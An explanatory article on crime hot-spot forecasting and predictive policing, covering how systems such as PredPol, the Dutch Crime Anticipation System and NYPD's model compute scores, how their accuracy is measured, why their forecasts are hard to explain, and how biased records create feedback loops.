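# Explaining crime hot spot and crime prediction models

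## What crime forecasts are and what it means to explain one

Crime forecasting uses statistical models to estimate where recorded crime will be highest over the coming hours, weeks or months and, less often, who is likely to be involved in it. Planning police work around these estimates is usually called predictive policing. Forecasting starts from the observation that crime clusters, with a few streets accounting for a large part of a city's burglaries or robberies. Criminologists call a small area of unusually high crime a hot spot. Recorded crime consists of offences that were reported to police, or that police found themselves, and then entered in a database, so unrecorded offences are missing from both the statistics and the forecasts.

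People who ask why a model picked a particular street can mean different things. Depending on what they mean, the answer may lie in the software, in criminology, in the forecast's track record or in a decision a police supervisor made that morning. Following one forecast from start to finish makes these differences easier to see.

### From a crime report to a patrol

*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) describes each step from crime report to forecast in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. First, someone entered a burglary, a car theft or a theft from a vehicle in the police records system. Once an hour, software sent the date, time, address and type of each new crime to an outside server, which converted the address into map coordinates. The researchers had divided each police division into square cells, 150 metres on a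 side. Every day at 4 a.m. the system refitted its model to the previous 365 days of crime and gave each cell a score for the coming shifts.

The score was an expected crime rate. It added a steady background rate, which was high in cells with many crimes over the year, to a temporary increase for each recent crime in the cell. That increase faded over the following days. The software ranked the cells by score and put the top twenty on a map. Before the shift, a patrol commander logged in and printed a sheet with the map and the nearest cross streets. Officers received the sheet at roll call, with instructions to use their available time to "get in the box" and to choose their own tactics there.

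A cell's place on that sheet depended partly on things that had little to do with crime. Mohler and colleagues picked 150 metres because it matched a city block in one of the divisions, and they call the 365-day window a subjective choice. The list stopped at twenty, so whether a cell appeared on it also depended on the scores of every other cell in the division. *Deep Learning for Crime Forecasting* (2025) acknowledges that grids divide a city arbitrarily and that two addresses in the same cell can even belong to different police precincts.

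Officers also could not tell from the sheet who or what had chosen the boxes. On randomly selected days a human crime analyst chose them, and the sheets looked identical except for where the boxes lay. Maps that look alike can be based on very different reasons. The Los Angeles analysts mostly placed their boxes on small clusters of recent crimes. In Kent, England, where the researchers compared forecasts without sending them to patrols, the analyst worked mainly from the homes and workplaces of prolific offenders.

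In some forces, another person interprets the map before patrols are sent out. The Dutch police used a model called the Crime Anticipation System, or CAS, until they began phasing it out on 1 December 2025. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)* entry, the model divided a police team's area into 125-metre squares. It counted the incidents of a given crime type in or around each square over a 12-week period, and the known suspects of that crime type who lived nearby. A logistic regression, a standard formula that turns weighted inputs into a probability, produced each square's score. Staff at the team's information hub then combined the map with other police information and wrote a recommendation on where to send people.

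*Hotspots and Blind Spots* (Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2018) reports on 23 months of fieldwork with these staff, known as intelligence officers. The developer of CAS had argued that patrol officers would not engage with a map alone and that someone had to add the "why, what and how". The intelligence officers drew on their own expertise to do this, and they increasingly steered police action by their own judgment. Yet the patrol officers became more convinced that the algorithm was objective. An officer at a briefing could therefore mistake a colleague's explanation for one from the algorithm.

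*Crime hotspot dynamics in residential burglary models with police response*, a 2026 modelling paper, points out that processing information, forecasting and allocating staff all delay the police response to an observed crime. By the time a patrol arrives, the crime pattern that produced the cell's score may have shifted.

### Places and people

Both systems just described score places. Other systems score people, and the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026) divides current practice into these two types. Rienks and Schuilenburg (2020) call them "predictive mapping", with CAS as the example, and "predictive identification", which police in Chicago used to estimate who would commit a crime or become a victim of one. In a more recent American case, the news outlet 404 Media, quoted on Techdirt's *predictive policing* page in September 2026, reported that Border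 Patrol units analyse people's financial activity and pass the results to local police, who stop drivers whom nobody suspects of a specific crime.

The distinction between forecasts about people and forecasts about places matters both in law and for explanation. The European Union's AI Act bans systems that assess a person's risk of offending solely from profiling or personality traits. Forecasts about locations fall outside that ban as long as they don't involve profiling individuals, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Someone who is given a risk score can demand an explanation of it, whereas a location's score applies to an area and whoever happens to be there.

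A forecast about places can still use data about people. CAS scored only squares, but one of its inputs was the number of known suspects living near each square. A square's score can therefore rise because of who lives nearby, and an explanation that mentions only geography would leave that out.

### Measuring whether a forecast is any good

Four measures recur in this field, and one invented example is enough to define them. Suppose a city is divided into 1,000 equal cells, and a model flags 50 of them before a month in which 100 crimes are recorded. Twenty of the crimes occur in flagged cells. Two of those cells have two crimes each and 16 have one, so 18 flagged cells have at least one crime. The other 80 crimes occur in 57 unflagged cells, which brings the total number of cells with crime to 75.

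Precision is the share of flagged cells where crime occurred, which is 18 of 50, or 36%. Recall is the share of cells with crime that the model flagged, which is 18 of 75, or 24%. Accuracy, the share of all cells that the model classified correctly, is of little use here. The model gets 911 of the 1,000 cells right, but a model that flagged nothing would get 925 right, because most cells have no crime in a given month.

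The Predictive Accuracy Index, or PAI, takes account of how much ground the police have to cover. Chainey, Tompson and Uhlig (2008), in *The Utility of Hotspot Mapping for Predicting Spatial Patterns of Crime*, introduced it because the simpler hit rate, the share of crimes that fall in flagged areas, reaches 100% for anyone who flags the whole city. Their formula divides the hit rate by the share of the area flagged:

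PAI = (n / N) / (a / A)

n is the number of crimes in the flagged area, N is the number in the whole study area, a is the size of the flagged area, and A is the size of the study area. In the example, 20% of the crime falls in 5% of the city, so the PAI is 4. Flagging cells at random would give a PAI of about 1.

The last measure, the AUC (short for "area under the curve"), measures how well the model ranks all the cells. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen cell with crime a higher score than a randomly chosen cell without. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The list of 50 flagged cells that the police receive does not determine the AUC. The example contains 75 × 925 = 69,375 possible pairs of a cell with crime and a cell without, and most of them involve two cells that the model did not flag. Depending on how the model ranked those cells,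 the AUC could be anywhere from 0.23 to 0.97 for the same list.

Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana (2026), in *From Data to Action*, nonetheless recommend measures of this kind for comparing models, provided that researchers read several of them together. They worry that a model can look artificially good when researchers judge it only on its highest scores. This is sound advice for choosing between models, but a commander who can patrol only 50 cells still needs to know how a model performs in its top 50. Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana also cite an earlier comparison by Rummens and Hardyns, in which the best model had a recall of about 30% and a precision of 27%.

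The PAI also has a weakness, which is that its values are hard to compare between districts of different sizes. In the trials by Mohler and colleagues, 4.7% of crime in the Southwest division of Los Angeles fell in the model's boxes, for a PAI of 3.5. In Maidstone, in Kent, 9.8% did, for a PAI of 85.2. Maidstone's hit rate was roughly twice as high, but its PAI was 24 times as high. Most of the difference arises because Maidstone is more than eleven times as large as Southwest, so twenty boxes cover only 0.11% of it, compared with 1.32% of Southwest.

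A PAI also does not measure how likely an officer is to find crime in a forecast box. The Southwest figures cover forty boxes a day for 117 days, or about 4,700 boxes, each active for one twelve-hour shift. Forty-six of the recorded crimes that the model was forecasting fell in them. Each box therefore had about a 1% chance of seeing one of these crimes during its shift, even though the model caught over twice as large a share of crime as the human analyst. In *Plotting Predictive Crime Curves*, Wheeler (2019) ranked areas by their past assaults to forecast homicide and concluded that "better than random predictions are not necessarily good enough". The ranking beat chance, but police would have had to cover many areas to capture a substantial number of killings.

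### What counts as an explanation

There are two routes to explaining a score. One is to use an interpretable model, simple enough that a person can follow how it gets from inputs to forecast. Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana adopt four criteria for this. The model has few elements, a person can reason through it, its parts make sense separately, and its inputs are things that practitioners understand and can act on. The other route starts with a model too complex to follow and applies a second method to it after training. The product is a post-hoc explanation, often a list of the inputs that mattered most. (SHAP, which divides the credit for one forecast among the inputs, is a common method of this kind.)

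Either sort of explanation can be global or local. Suppose a model gives a cell two points for each burglary in the past 12 weeks and one point if it contains a bar, then puts every cell with seven or more points on the patrol list. That rule is a global explanation because it describes how the model treats any cell in the city. A local explanation covers a single cell. For example, a cell with four burglaries and a bar is on the list because it has nine points, eight from the burglaries and one from the bar.

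Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model computed. Suppose someone tells a resident that this cell is on the list because of the bar. Many people would find the claim plausible, but it is unfaithful. Without the bar the cell would have eight points and stay on the list, and without the burglaries it would have one point and drop off. Anyone can check this by hand because the rule is so short. A post-hoc explanation of a complex model needs a deliberate test, because its readers cannot see the model's computation.

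A faithful explanation of a model can still mislead people about the world outside it. If the police database put two of the four burglaries at the wrong address, "eight points from burglaries" would still explain the score exactly, even though those two burglaries happened elsewhere.

### Four questions in "why this cell?"

Someone who asks why a cell is on the list may want to know how the model computed its score. A faithful local explanation answers that question completely.

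They may instead want to know why crime happens there, which the score does little to explain. Reinhart and Greenhouse (2018), in *Self-exciting point processes with spatial covariates*, distinguish two reasons why crimes recur in one place. The place may have a lasting feature that attracts offenders, or one crime may temporarily raise the risk of another, for instance because a burglar returns to familiar ground. These causes need different responses, but crime records alone often cannot tell them apart. In one of their simulations, a feature with no effect on crime appeared to increase it because it lay beside a feature that did have an effect, and the crimes there had set off others nearby. Their own model estimates both effects together, but they warn that unmeasured features make any such model hard to interpret. A weight on "bar nearby" is therefore weak evidence that bars cause crime.

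A third possible meaning of explaining a forecast is showing whether anyone should believe it. That depends on the forecast's precision, recall and PAI on later data, and on the quality of the records. Even a clear description of the arithmetic cannot settle it. The Dutch Algorithm Register entry lists as one limit of CAS that an absence of crime reports does not always mean an area needs no extra police.

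Finally, someone may ask why officers came to a particular area. Analysts, commanders and officers make that decision in limited time, using the model's forecast along with other information, and patrols may not follow the map. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen*, a set of answers to parliament, the Dutch justice minister, van Weel (2026), wrote that a check on an individual needs its own legal basis and cannot rest on a risk score alone. If so, "the system flagged the area" is never a sufficient answer to a person whom police have stopped.

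Who is asking usually indicates which meaning matters most.

| Who asks | What they chiefly need to know | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | How the model computed the score, and whether to believe it | Inputs and weights for the cell; past hits and misses |
| Officer | Whether to believe the forecast, and what is behind the crime there | Precision in plain numbers; details of recent incidents |
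| Commander | Whether the forecast justifies the patrol hours, and whether the place has a lasting problem | Precision and PAI for the number of cells the force can cover; separate study of causes |
| Resident | Why police keep coming, and why crime happens there | The reasons for the deployment, from the person who decided on it; evidence on causes |
| Auditor | How the system computes scores, how well they hold up, and how police use them | Code, data, test results and patrol records |
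| Court | Why police acted against this person in this place | The facts the officer had, and the part the score played |

CAS is an example of how answering one of these questions can leave another open. According to van Weel, Amnesty International objected that it was unclear how the system arrived at certain predictions and what it contributed to safety. In April 2021 the police decided to release its pseudocode (an outline of the program's steps) and its list of variables, according to a parliamentary answer in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's publications site. This partly addressed the objection about predictions, but not the one about safety. In March 2026, after the police had dropped the system, van Weel wrote that its exact operational value had been unclear.

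## Why crime forecasts are hard to explain

Jenna Burrell (2016), in *How the Machine 'Thinks'*, gives three reasons why people cannot tell how an algorithm works. Its owner may keep it secret, the person looking may lack the training to read code, or the system may be too complex for even specialists to follow. Crime forecasting has all three problems, and two more that would remain even if the models were completely open. Some models use inputs that don't correspond to anything police deal with, and crime data record what police did as well as what offenders did.

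PredPol, the commercial system based on the model that Mohler and colleagues tested in Los Angeles, shows how limited the benefits of openness can be. Its published core formula adds a steady rate for each box to short-lived increases after recent crimes. Brantingham summarized the product as "event data + math" in *PredPol is not a Black Box*, a company presentation to the New York police. A column from the American Mathematical Society points out that publication makes it easier for outsiders to test what advice the algorithm would give.

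Yet the formula gives an officer little explanation of why a box was flagged. The reason is always roughly that police recorded more crime there, over the past year or the past few days, than in most other boxes. An officer who knows the area could have guessed that. Knowing how much of the score came from the past few days would help, since a sudden burst of crime might mean that one burglar is working one street. The formula computes that part separately, so the software could have shown it. Burrell's categories don't quite cover this case, because the explanation is public and easy to put into plain English but contains very little information.

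The company's forecasts were less open than its formula. The Markup (2021) reported that predictive policing software had received few independent reviews because the companies had not released their raw data. Outsiders could therefore study the method but could not check the forecasts it had given a police force in a given week. *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* reports that the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in spring 2020, after years of local resistance.

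### Secrecy

Chicago's Strategic Subject List was hard to explain because the police withheld the model's weights. The list scored people by their estimated risk of involvement in a shooting, using only a few inputs, so a single page of numbers could have explained every score. Without the weights, someone who knows only that age and arrests count cannot tell whether a 19-year-old man with two arrests scores higher than a 40-year-old man with six, or whether one more arrest would matter.

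The people affected had an obvious interest in that page. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) describes how, in late 2013, a police commander came unannounced to the home of Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man on Chicago's South Side, and warned him not to commit any further crimes. Officers had a score but no clear instructions for using it. *Predictions put into practice*, a 2016 evaluation by Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, found that people on the list were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. It suggests that some officers may have used the list to find leads for closing shooting cases, which would mean they treated a forecast of risk as a reason for suspicion.

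Records from New York show in more detail what is kept secret. In June 2016 the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, asked the city's police department for its records on predictive policing. The department refused the whole request, and the institute sued that December. The Brennan Center's *NYPD Predictive Policing Timeline* (2021) follows the dispute to April 2019, when the department finished releasing about 2,600 pages.

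The police made two main arguments. The first was that the records contained trade secrets of PredPol, Azavea and Keystats, three companies whose software the department had tried out in 2016. The second was that if the weights of the department's own model became public, anyone with programming skills could combine them with public crime data and reproduce the forecasts, which would endanger officers. In *Brennan Ctr. for Justice v New York City Police Dept* (Jaffe, 2017), the judge rejected the trade-secret claim for the companies' sales materials and emails. The official who made the claim had offered no facts about the market, and the judge called his fear of scaring off other vendors "fatally speculative". She ordered the police to hand over those emails, past forecasts and the working notes of Evan Levine, who had developed the department's model.

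She did not order the release of the input data, because the Brennan Center had asked for them too late in the case. It had also withdrawn its request for the algorithm and code, so the court never had to decide whether police may keep those secret.

Levine's notes show that the model was simple. It divided the city into boxes 500 feet on a side and gave each past crime in a box a weight that depended on how many days ago it had happened. A box's score was the sum of these weights. The model used three weighting formulas for different groups of crimes, including one for burglaries, shootings, murder and rape. The department blacked out all three formulas, so New Yorkers can read that the age of a shooting affects a box's score, but not by how much.

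The input data stayed hidden too. NYPD (2018) turned down a separate request for the data behind six of the department's algorithms, saying the request did not reasonably describe a record. Most past forecasts were also missing, and a police official swore that the tool did not "store, maintain, or recreate" them. This record-keeping failure is in one way worse than secrecy, because the department itself could not later explain why its model had flagged a particular corner on a given night.

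A slide from July 2015 in the same notes lists "black-box algorithms" among the weaknesses of commercial products, because precinct commanders did not find them compelling and the department could not adjust them. The police wanted vendors to give them the kind of explanation they later refused to give the public. Their worry that offenders would read the forecasts has some merit, but it applies less to old forecasts than to current ones, and PredPol had already published its formula.

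### Complexity

New York's model also shows how a forecast can become harder to explain as it becomes more accurate. Levine compared three ways of choosing ten boxes per precinct each week, using shootings from April 2014 to March 2015. Choosing boxes by their number of shootings in the previous 28 days captured 3.5% of the next week's shootings. The weighted sum then in use captured 14.7%. A test version captured 20%, but it also used the season, emergency calls about gunfire and details of each shooting such as gang involvement, and machine learning set its weights. It would have taken much longer to explain than the weighted sum, which an analyst could describe in one sentence.

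Some recent research models are much harder to explain. *Learning A Universal Crime Predictor with Knowledge-guided Hypernetworks* (Karimova, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model meant to learn from cities that classify crimes differently, so that New York's "larceny" could inform forecasts of Chicago's "theft". The researchers first linked Wikipedia entries on crimes, laws and associated objects into a graph with 3,068 nodes and 5,009 connections. Software then used random walks through the graph to turn each entry into a list of numbers, giving related entries similar lists.

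A neural network called a hypernetwork then takes the list of numbers for one type of crime and produces the weights of a second network. This second network combines past crime counts for each area of the city with those of connected areas, gives some past days more importance than others, and outputs the expected count for the next period. Forecasting errors during training also change the lists of numbers, which gradually move away from the values first derived from Wikipedia's links.

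Disclosure solves Chicago's problem but does little to explain this model's forecasts. If the developers published every line of code and every number, a reader could rerun the forecast exactly but still couldn't say why one area's expected thefts had gone up. A reader can look up how many points a burglary counts for in a scorecard, but here another network calculates the weights applied to thefts, and none of them stands for anything in particular.

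Karimova and colleagues report better accuracy than earlier models in both cities. But their forecasts cover areas 3 kilometres on a side, each large enough to hold 400 of the 150-metre boxes from the Los Angeles trials. Even a perfect explanation of a forecast for an area that large would be of little use to a patrol commander.

### Inputs that match no police category

Even a simple, public model can rely on inputs that are of no use to an officer. Before the New York trial, the department asked each company what data it wanted, and the Brennan Center's *NYPD Predictive Policing Third Party Vendors* (2021) lists the answers. PredPol needed the type, time and location of each crime. Azavea, which made HunchLab, also wanted the locations of schools, hospitals, subway entrances, methadone clinics, pawn shops and laundries, among other places.

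Keystats planned to go much further by adding census figures such as the median age at first marriage, the number of divorces in the past year, the typical length of current marriages and how people travel to work. The department had told vendors that they could, and probably should, bring in outside data.

Such figures may well improve a forecast. Places where people marry young may differ from others in income, age and housing, and a model can use these differences without anyone knowing which of them matters. But police have no category for "area with a low median age at first marriage". Officers can't spot it from a car or be assigned to deal with it. If it contributed heavily to a score, a faithful explanation would have to mention it, but this wouldn't help an officer decide what to do on arrival.

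Explanations in familiar words can still be ambiguous. Officers know what a pawn shop is, but "pawn shop nearby" could suggest that thieves sell goods there, that the street is busy or that the neighbourhood is poor, and each reading calls for a different response. Describing a marriage statistic as "neighbourhood conditions" would make it easier to understand but would hide what the model used.

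Keystats also took as an input the number of stop-and-frisk encounters, in which officers stop and search people on the street. This number directly measures police activity. Past crime, a more common input, can also reflect police activity, though less obviously.

### Data that record policing as well as crime

A resident could receive a complete and accurate explanation of how a score was computed, such as "this area ranks first because the database holds 609 drug incidents here", and still get a false picture of where people use drugs.

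Lum and Isaac examined this possibility in Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without police data, they built a synthetic population, an artificial set of residents that matched census data on each neighbourhood. They used a national health survey to estimate how many of these residents took drugs. They then ran PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland's police records of drug crime. The records came from 2010 and 2011 and included reports that led to no arrest, according to *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), where both researchers worked.

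The survey suggested that drug use was spread across much of the city, while in police records it was concentrated in a few neighbourhoods. According to HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias*, the algorithm would have "simply sent police back" to places they were already over-policing. Lum and Isaac calculated that it would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in both groups. When they assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to its data, the gap in predicted crime between targeted and other places widened.

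*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) shows the size of the mismatch by comparing two regions in the same data. The region with the most police records had 609 recorded drug incidents, and another region, chosen at random, had 7, a ratio of 87 to 1. The survey-based estimates were 3.69 and 2.36 incidents of drug use a day, a ratio of about 1.6 to 1.

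Policing may not explain all of that gap. The study assumes that people commit drug crimes where they live, but a survey of drug use is little guide to street dealing, which may actually be concentrated in a few places. The study is also a simulation and, as The Markup notes, used none of PredPol's actual forecasts. The Los Angeles trials concerned burglary and vehicle crime rather than drug crime. The Oakland result is therefore good evidence that the published algorithm reproduces a skew in its data, but much weaker evidence about what any force's burglary forecasts did.

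### How a feedback loop works

Ensign and colleagues use a mathematical model to explain how patrols and records can reinforce each other. One officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn holds balls marked A or B, and each morning the officer draws one, goes to that area and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball with the same letter goes into the urn. The balls represent the crime database, so areas with more recorded crime get more patrols. In the simplest version, nobody else reports crime.

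Suppose that the two areas have exactly the same crime rate and that the urn starts with one ball for each. Days without a discovery change nothing. If the first three discoveries all happen in A, the urn develops like this:

| Crimes discovered | A balls | B balls | Chance that the next patrol goes to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 80% |

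The chance that the first three discoveries all come from A is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, or one in four, and the chance for B is the same. So half the time, the first three discoveries all come from one area, and the officer then goes there on four days out of five. If the officer had tossed a coin every morning, the first three would come from the same area only a quarter of the time.

The imbalance does not correct itself. If A and B have equal crime rates, every long-run split of patrols between them is equally likely from this starting point. A larger database makes the starting split persist. If the urn began with Oakland's 609 and 7 balls, the officer would go to the first area about 99% of the time, even if both areas had the same amount of crime.

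Unequal crime rates make the outcome more extreme. Suppose the officer finds crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. When B has half the balls, it gets 52.4% of the new ones. When it has 90%, it gets 90.8%. B's share of new balls always exceeds its current share, so its share keeps growing. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run the officer goes only to B, whereas a fair allocation would have sent 52.4% of patrols there.

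With such similar areas, the patrols diverge slowly. If the urn starts with one ball for each area and follows the average drift, ignoring chance, B needs about 3,000 discovered crimes to reach two-thirds of the urn, which would take a single officer some 80 years. The model is therefore better read here as a proof that nothing pulls the patrols back than as a forecast of how fast they will diverge. They diverge faster when discovery rates are higher. Ensign and colleagues ran a simulation with the Oakland estimates and removed 1% of the balls each day, to mimic a model that drops old crimes. Within 1,000 days, all the simulated patrols were going to the region with the most records.

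The usual test of a forecast would not reveal the error. Once all patrols go to B, all discovered crimes are in B, so a model that flags B has a perfect hit rate no matter how much crime occurs in A.

Ensign and colleagues propose filtering the forecasting software's data without changing the software. If police spend 90% of their time in one area, the system should discard 90% of the crimes they discover there, and only 10% of those they discover in the other area. In the simulations, this brought patrols close to the true proportions. The correction requires police to know where they patrolled and which crimes they discovered themselves.

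### The reply from burglary

Defenders of place-based forecasting can answer that drug offences are an unusually bad case. Police mostly find drug crimes by looking for them, but burglary victims usually call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. So a burglary forecast should depend much less on where officers went last month.

Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, cites evidence that supports this. In a study of 26 large American cities by Levitt, 10% more officers per resident was associated with a rise of only 1.54% in the rate at which households reported larcenies, which, like burglaries, are reported by victims. By contrast, after New York's police changed their strategy in the 1990s, arrests for possessing marijuana in public rose 21-fold, from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003. The housing police alone went from no such arrests to 3,769. Marijuana use is very unlikely to have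 risen 21-fold over the same period.

The urn model also supports the reply, more strongly than the summary by Ensign and colleagues suggests. They extend the model so that residents report crimes in both areas every day, wherever the officer is. For the areas with crime rates of 10% and 11%, with reported and discovered crimes weighted equally, their formula shows B's share of patrols settling at 53.6%, against a correct share of 52.4%. Without the reports, B would eventually have received every patrol. For the Oakland pair with 609 and 7 records, the same formula gives 66% instead of the correct 61%. Ensign and colleagues are right that reports do not remove the feedback loop, but in these examples reports remove most of its effect. In their simulations of PredPol itself, however, the forecasts still seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reported crimes.

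The calculation also assumes that residents of both areas report crime at the same rate, which may be untrue. Isaac cites American survey research in which victims reported only 32% of property crimes, and a British study in which unemployed and low-income people were less likely than others to report. Reporting also depends on trust in the police. After Milwaukee officers beat Frank Jude, residents of the city's minority neighbourhoods made an estimated 22,200 fewer emergency calls than they otherwise would have.

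Burglary records can also distort a forecast, because they understate crime where victims have stopped calling the police. This is the opposite of the error in drug records, which overstate crime where police look hardest. An explanation such as "few recent burglaries here" might accurately describe why a model gave a neighbourhood a low score, even if many burglaries there go unreported because residents have little faith in the police.

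### Predicting crime and causing it

Even with perfect records, it would be a mistake to treat an explanation of a forecast as a plan of action. If a methadone clinic raises a cell's score, it does not follow that closing the clinic would reduce crime.

An invented city shows how a model can give a large weight to a feature that has no effect on crime. The city has 100 cells on busy commercial streets, each with five robberies a year, and 900 quiet cells with one each. Clinics have no effect on robbery, but 18 of the city's 20 clinics are on busy streets because patients need public transport. Cells with a clinic therefore average 4.6 robberies a year, and cells without one average about 1.3. If a model includes clinic locations but not street type, giving clinics a large weight improves its predictions, even though closing all 20 clinics would not change the number of robberies. Adding street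 type would fix this error, but analysts can add only factors that someone has measured.

Sometimes a variable's apparent effect even has the wrong sign. Keystats asked New York for the number of patrol officers or the budget for them. Police departments tend to send more officers where there is more crime, so a model could associate more officers with more crime. Someone who interpreted that association as causal would conclude that withdrawing officers reduces crime.

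A real cause of crime can also be useless for forecasting. If every street in a city has equally poor lighting, lighting cannot help a model rank one cell above another, so its weight will be zero. Better lamps might still prevent robberies everywhere. To find out, the city would have to install them on some streets and compare those with similar streets where nothing changed. Forecasters don't need to run that experiment because the ranking can be accurate without it.

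## Models whose parts can be read directly

Crime prediction models do not have to be secret or complex. Several widely used ones have published formulas that an analyst can work through on paper for a single cell. The parts of the score have everyday meanings, such as the burglaries nearby, the break-in two days ago or the bar on the next block. Explanations taken directly from the formula describe the model accurately, but they can still mislead people about actual crime in the area, in ways that differ with the model's design.

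### Kernel density estimation

A kernel density estimate is a smoothed map of past crimes. The software places a small mound over the location of each crime, highest in the middle and lower further out, and adds the mounds together. If the mounds have the shape of a normal curve, which is the most common choice, a cell's score is

score = sum over past crimes of exp(−d² / 2h²) / 2πh²

Here d is the distance from the crime to the centre of the cell, and h is the bandwidth, which sets how wide the mounds are. The divisor 2πh² is the same for every cell, so dropping it does not change the ranking. Without it, a crime at the cell's centre counts as 1, a crime one bandwidth away as 0.61, and a crime three bandwidths away as 0.01.

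The formula lets an analyst explain that a cell ranks high because police recorded many burglaries close to it, and list those burglaries with their weights. The weakness of this explanation is that what counts as "close" depends entirely on the bandwidth.

In an invented example, cell A is on a terrace where burglars broke into three houses, each 50 metres from the cell's centre, with no other burglaries within a kilometre. Cell B is in the middle of a park where nobody lives, but burglars broke into eight houses spaced evenly around the park's edge, each 300 metres from the cell's centre.

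| Bandwidth | Score of A (terrace) | Score of B (park) |
|---|---|---|
| 130 metres | 2.79 | 0.56 |
| 300 metres | 2.96 | 4.85 |

The terrace scores five times as high as the park with the narrow bandwidth, but the park ranks first with the wide one. The park's empty centre then scores higher than the burgled houses around it, which get 3.73 each. The burglaries are the same in both rows. An officer sent to the park would be told, correctly, that there were many burglaries close by, but the park itself has nothing to burgle.

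Both bandwidths come from *Self-Exciting Point Process Modeling of Crime* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2011), which used a smoothed map of burglary in the San Fernando Valley in Los Angeles as one part of a larger model. Cross-validation, a standard method that checks a map against data left out when making it, gave a bandwidth of about 300 metres. Choosing the bandwidth that captured the most future burglaries gave 130 metres. An analyst could defend either choice, but the two would give opposite answers about the terrace and the park.

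Practical guidance leaves the choice of bandwidth to judgment. Ned Levine's *Kernel Density Interpolation*, a chapter of the manual for the CrimeStat mapping software, compares maps of Baltimore County with bandwidths of half a mile, one mile and two miles. The half-mile map has many separate peaks, and the two-mile map blurs them together. Levine warns that when there are few crimes, the peaks of a fine-grained map may be only random variation. He recommends choosing the map that fits the experience of the officers who work in the area.

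That advice may remove some implausible results, but it makes the map less useful as an explanation. If an analyst picks the bandwidth because the resulting hot spots match what officers already believe, the map is not independent evidence that the officers are right.

By default, CrimeStat widens the bandwidth around each place until it includes at least 100 crimes, so that every estimate rests on a similar amount of data. On the same map, "close" could then mean within a few streets in the city centre and within several kilometres in a quiet suburb.

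Chainey and colleagues found "no universal doctrine" for setting the bandwidth either, and they repeat an earlier review's warning that police are drawn in by the maps' "visual lure" and stop questioning them. In *Kernel density estimation and hotspot mapping*, Hart and Zandbergen (2014) found that the interpolation method affected accuracy considerably, the bandwidth somewhat, and the grid cell size little or not at all.

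It is also unclear whether the smoothing improves predictions. In two London boroughs, Chainey and colleagues found that kernel density maps consistently predicted crime better than ellipses drawn around clusters, shaded census areas or plain counts per grid cell. But *Exploring Violent and Property Crime Geographically* concludes that the method may be unnecessary for predicting where crime will be reported. In *Mapping the Risk Terrain for Crime Using Machine Learning*, Wheeler and Steenbeek (2020) forecast robberies in Dallas with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It did far better than kernel density but only slightly better than counts of earlier robberies, so the counts must also have beaten kernel density. Where a count predicts as well as kernel density, it is a better explanation, because "eleven robberies in this cell last year" doesn't depend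 on a choice of bandwidth.

Neither a count nor a smoothed map shows why the crimes happened. Chainey writes in the slides *Understanding hotspots* that a kernel density map "still only describes a pattern" and that the next step is to work out why the hot spot exists.

### Self-exciting point processes

A basic kernel density map gives a burglary from eleven months ago the same weight as one from yesterday. A self-exciting point process takes account of timing. Seismologists developed models of this kind for earthquakes, which raise the risk of aftershocks nearby, and the 2011 paper by Mohler and colleagues adapted them to burglary. In the simplified version for a single cell, the expected number of crimes per day is

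rate = background + sum over past crimes of θω × exp(−ω × days since the crime)

The background is the cell's steady rate. θ (theta) is the average number of further crimes that each crime directly sets off, and ω (omega) controls how quickly the effect fades. If ω is 0.1 per day, the effect halves about every seven days.

Suppose a cell has a background of 0.02 burglaries a day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1. Burglars struck there 2 days ago and 10 days ago. Since θω is 0.02, the calculation is:

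| Part of the rate | Calculation | Burglaries per day | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.02 | 0.020 | 46% |
| Burglary 2 days ago | 0.02 × exp(−0.2) | 0.016 | 37% |
| Burglary 10 days ago | 0.02 × exp(−1) | 0.007 | 17% |
| Total | | 0.044 | 100% |

An analyst can turn this into a useful briefing: "A little under half of today's risk is normal for this cell. The rest comes from two recent burglaries and will halve in a week if nothing else happens."

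The software also calculates these shares to fit the model. Nobody observes which burglaries led to others, so the software infers this. It starts with guesses for θ, ω and the background rates. For each burglary in the records, it then works out the probability that the burglary belonged to the background and the probability that each earlier burglary set it off. A burglary in the example cell today would count as 46% background, 37% a result of the recent burglary and 17% a result of the older one.

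The software then revises its guess. The new θ is the sum of all the set-off fractions divided by the number of burglaries. A cell's new background is the sum of its background fractions divided by the number of days. The two steps repeat until the numbers barely change. A θ of 0.2 therefore also means that the model attributes about one burglary in five to an earlier one.

The 2011 paper suggests that police could use this split to tell places with lasting problems from places where risk is only temporarily high. In the San Fernando Valley, the model attributed 706 of 5,376 burglaries, or 13.1%, to an earlier burglary. About 63% of these were at the same house as the earlier burglary. The risk of another burglary was especially high in the first day or two, which the researchers put down to sprees in which one burglar visits several neighbouring houses.

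### What PredPol's version left out

PredPol's version, which Mohler and colleagues tested in the Los Angeles trials, is simpler than the 2011 model. In the 2011 model, a burglary raises the rate at nearby locations as well as at the same address, but in the trial version it raises the rate only in its own 150-metre box. A burglary just across the boundary therefore does not change the box's score, although in the 2011 analysis the extra risk typically reached 50 to 100 metres from the first house. The explanation "No recent burglaries contributed to this score" could accurately describe the calculation while leaving out a nearby burglary that may have raised the risk inside the box.

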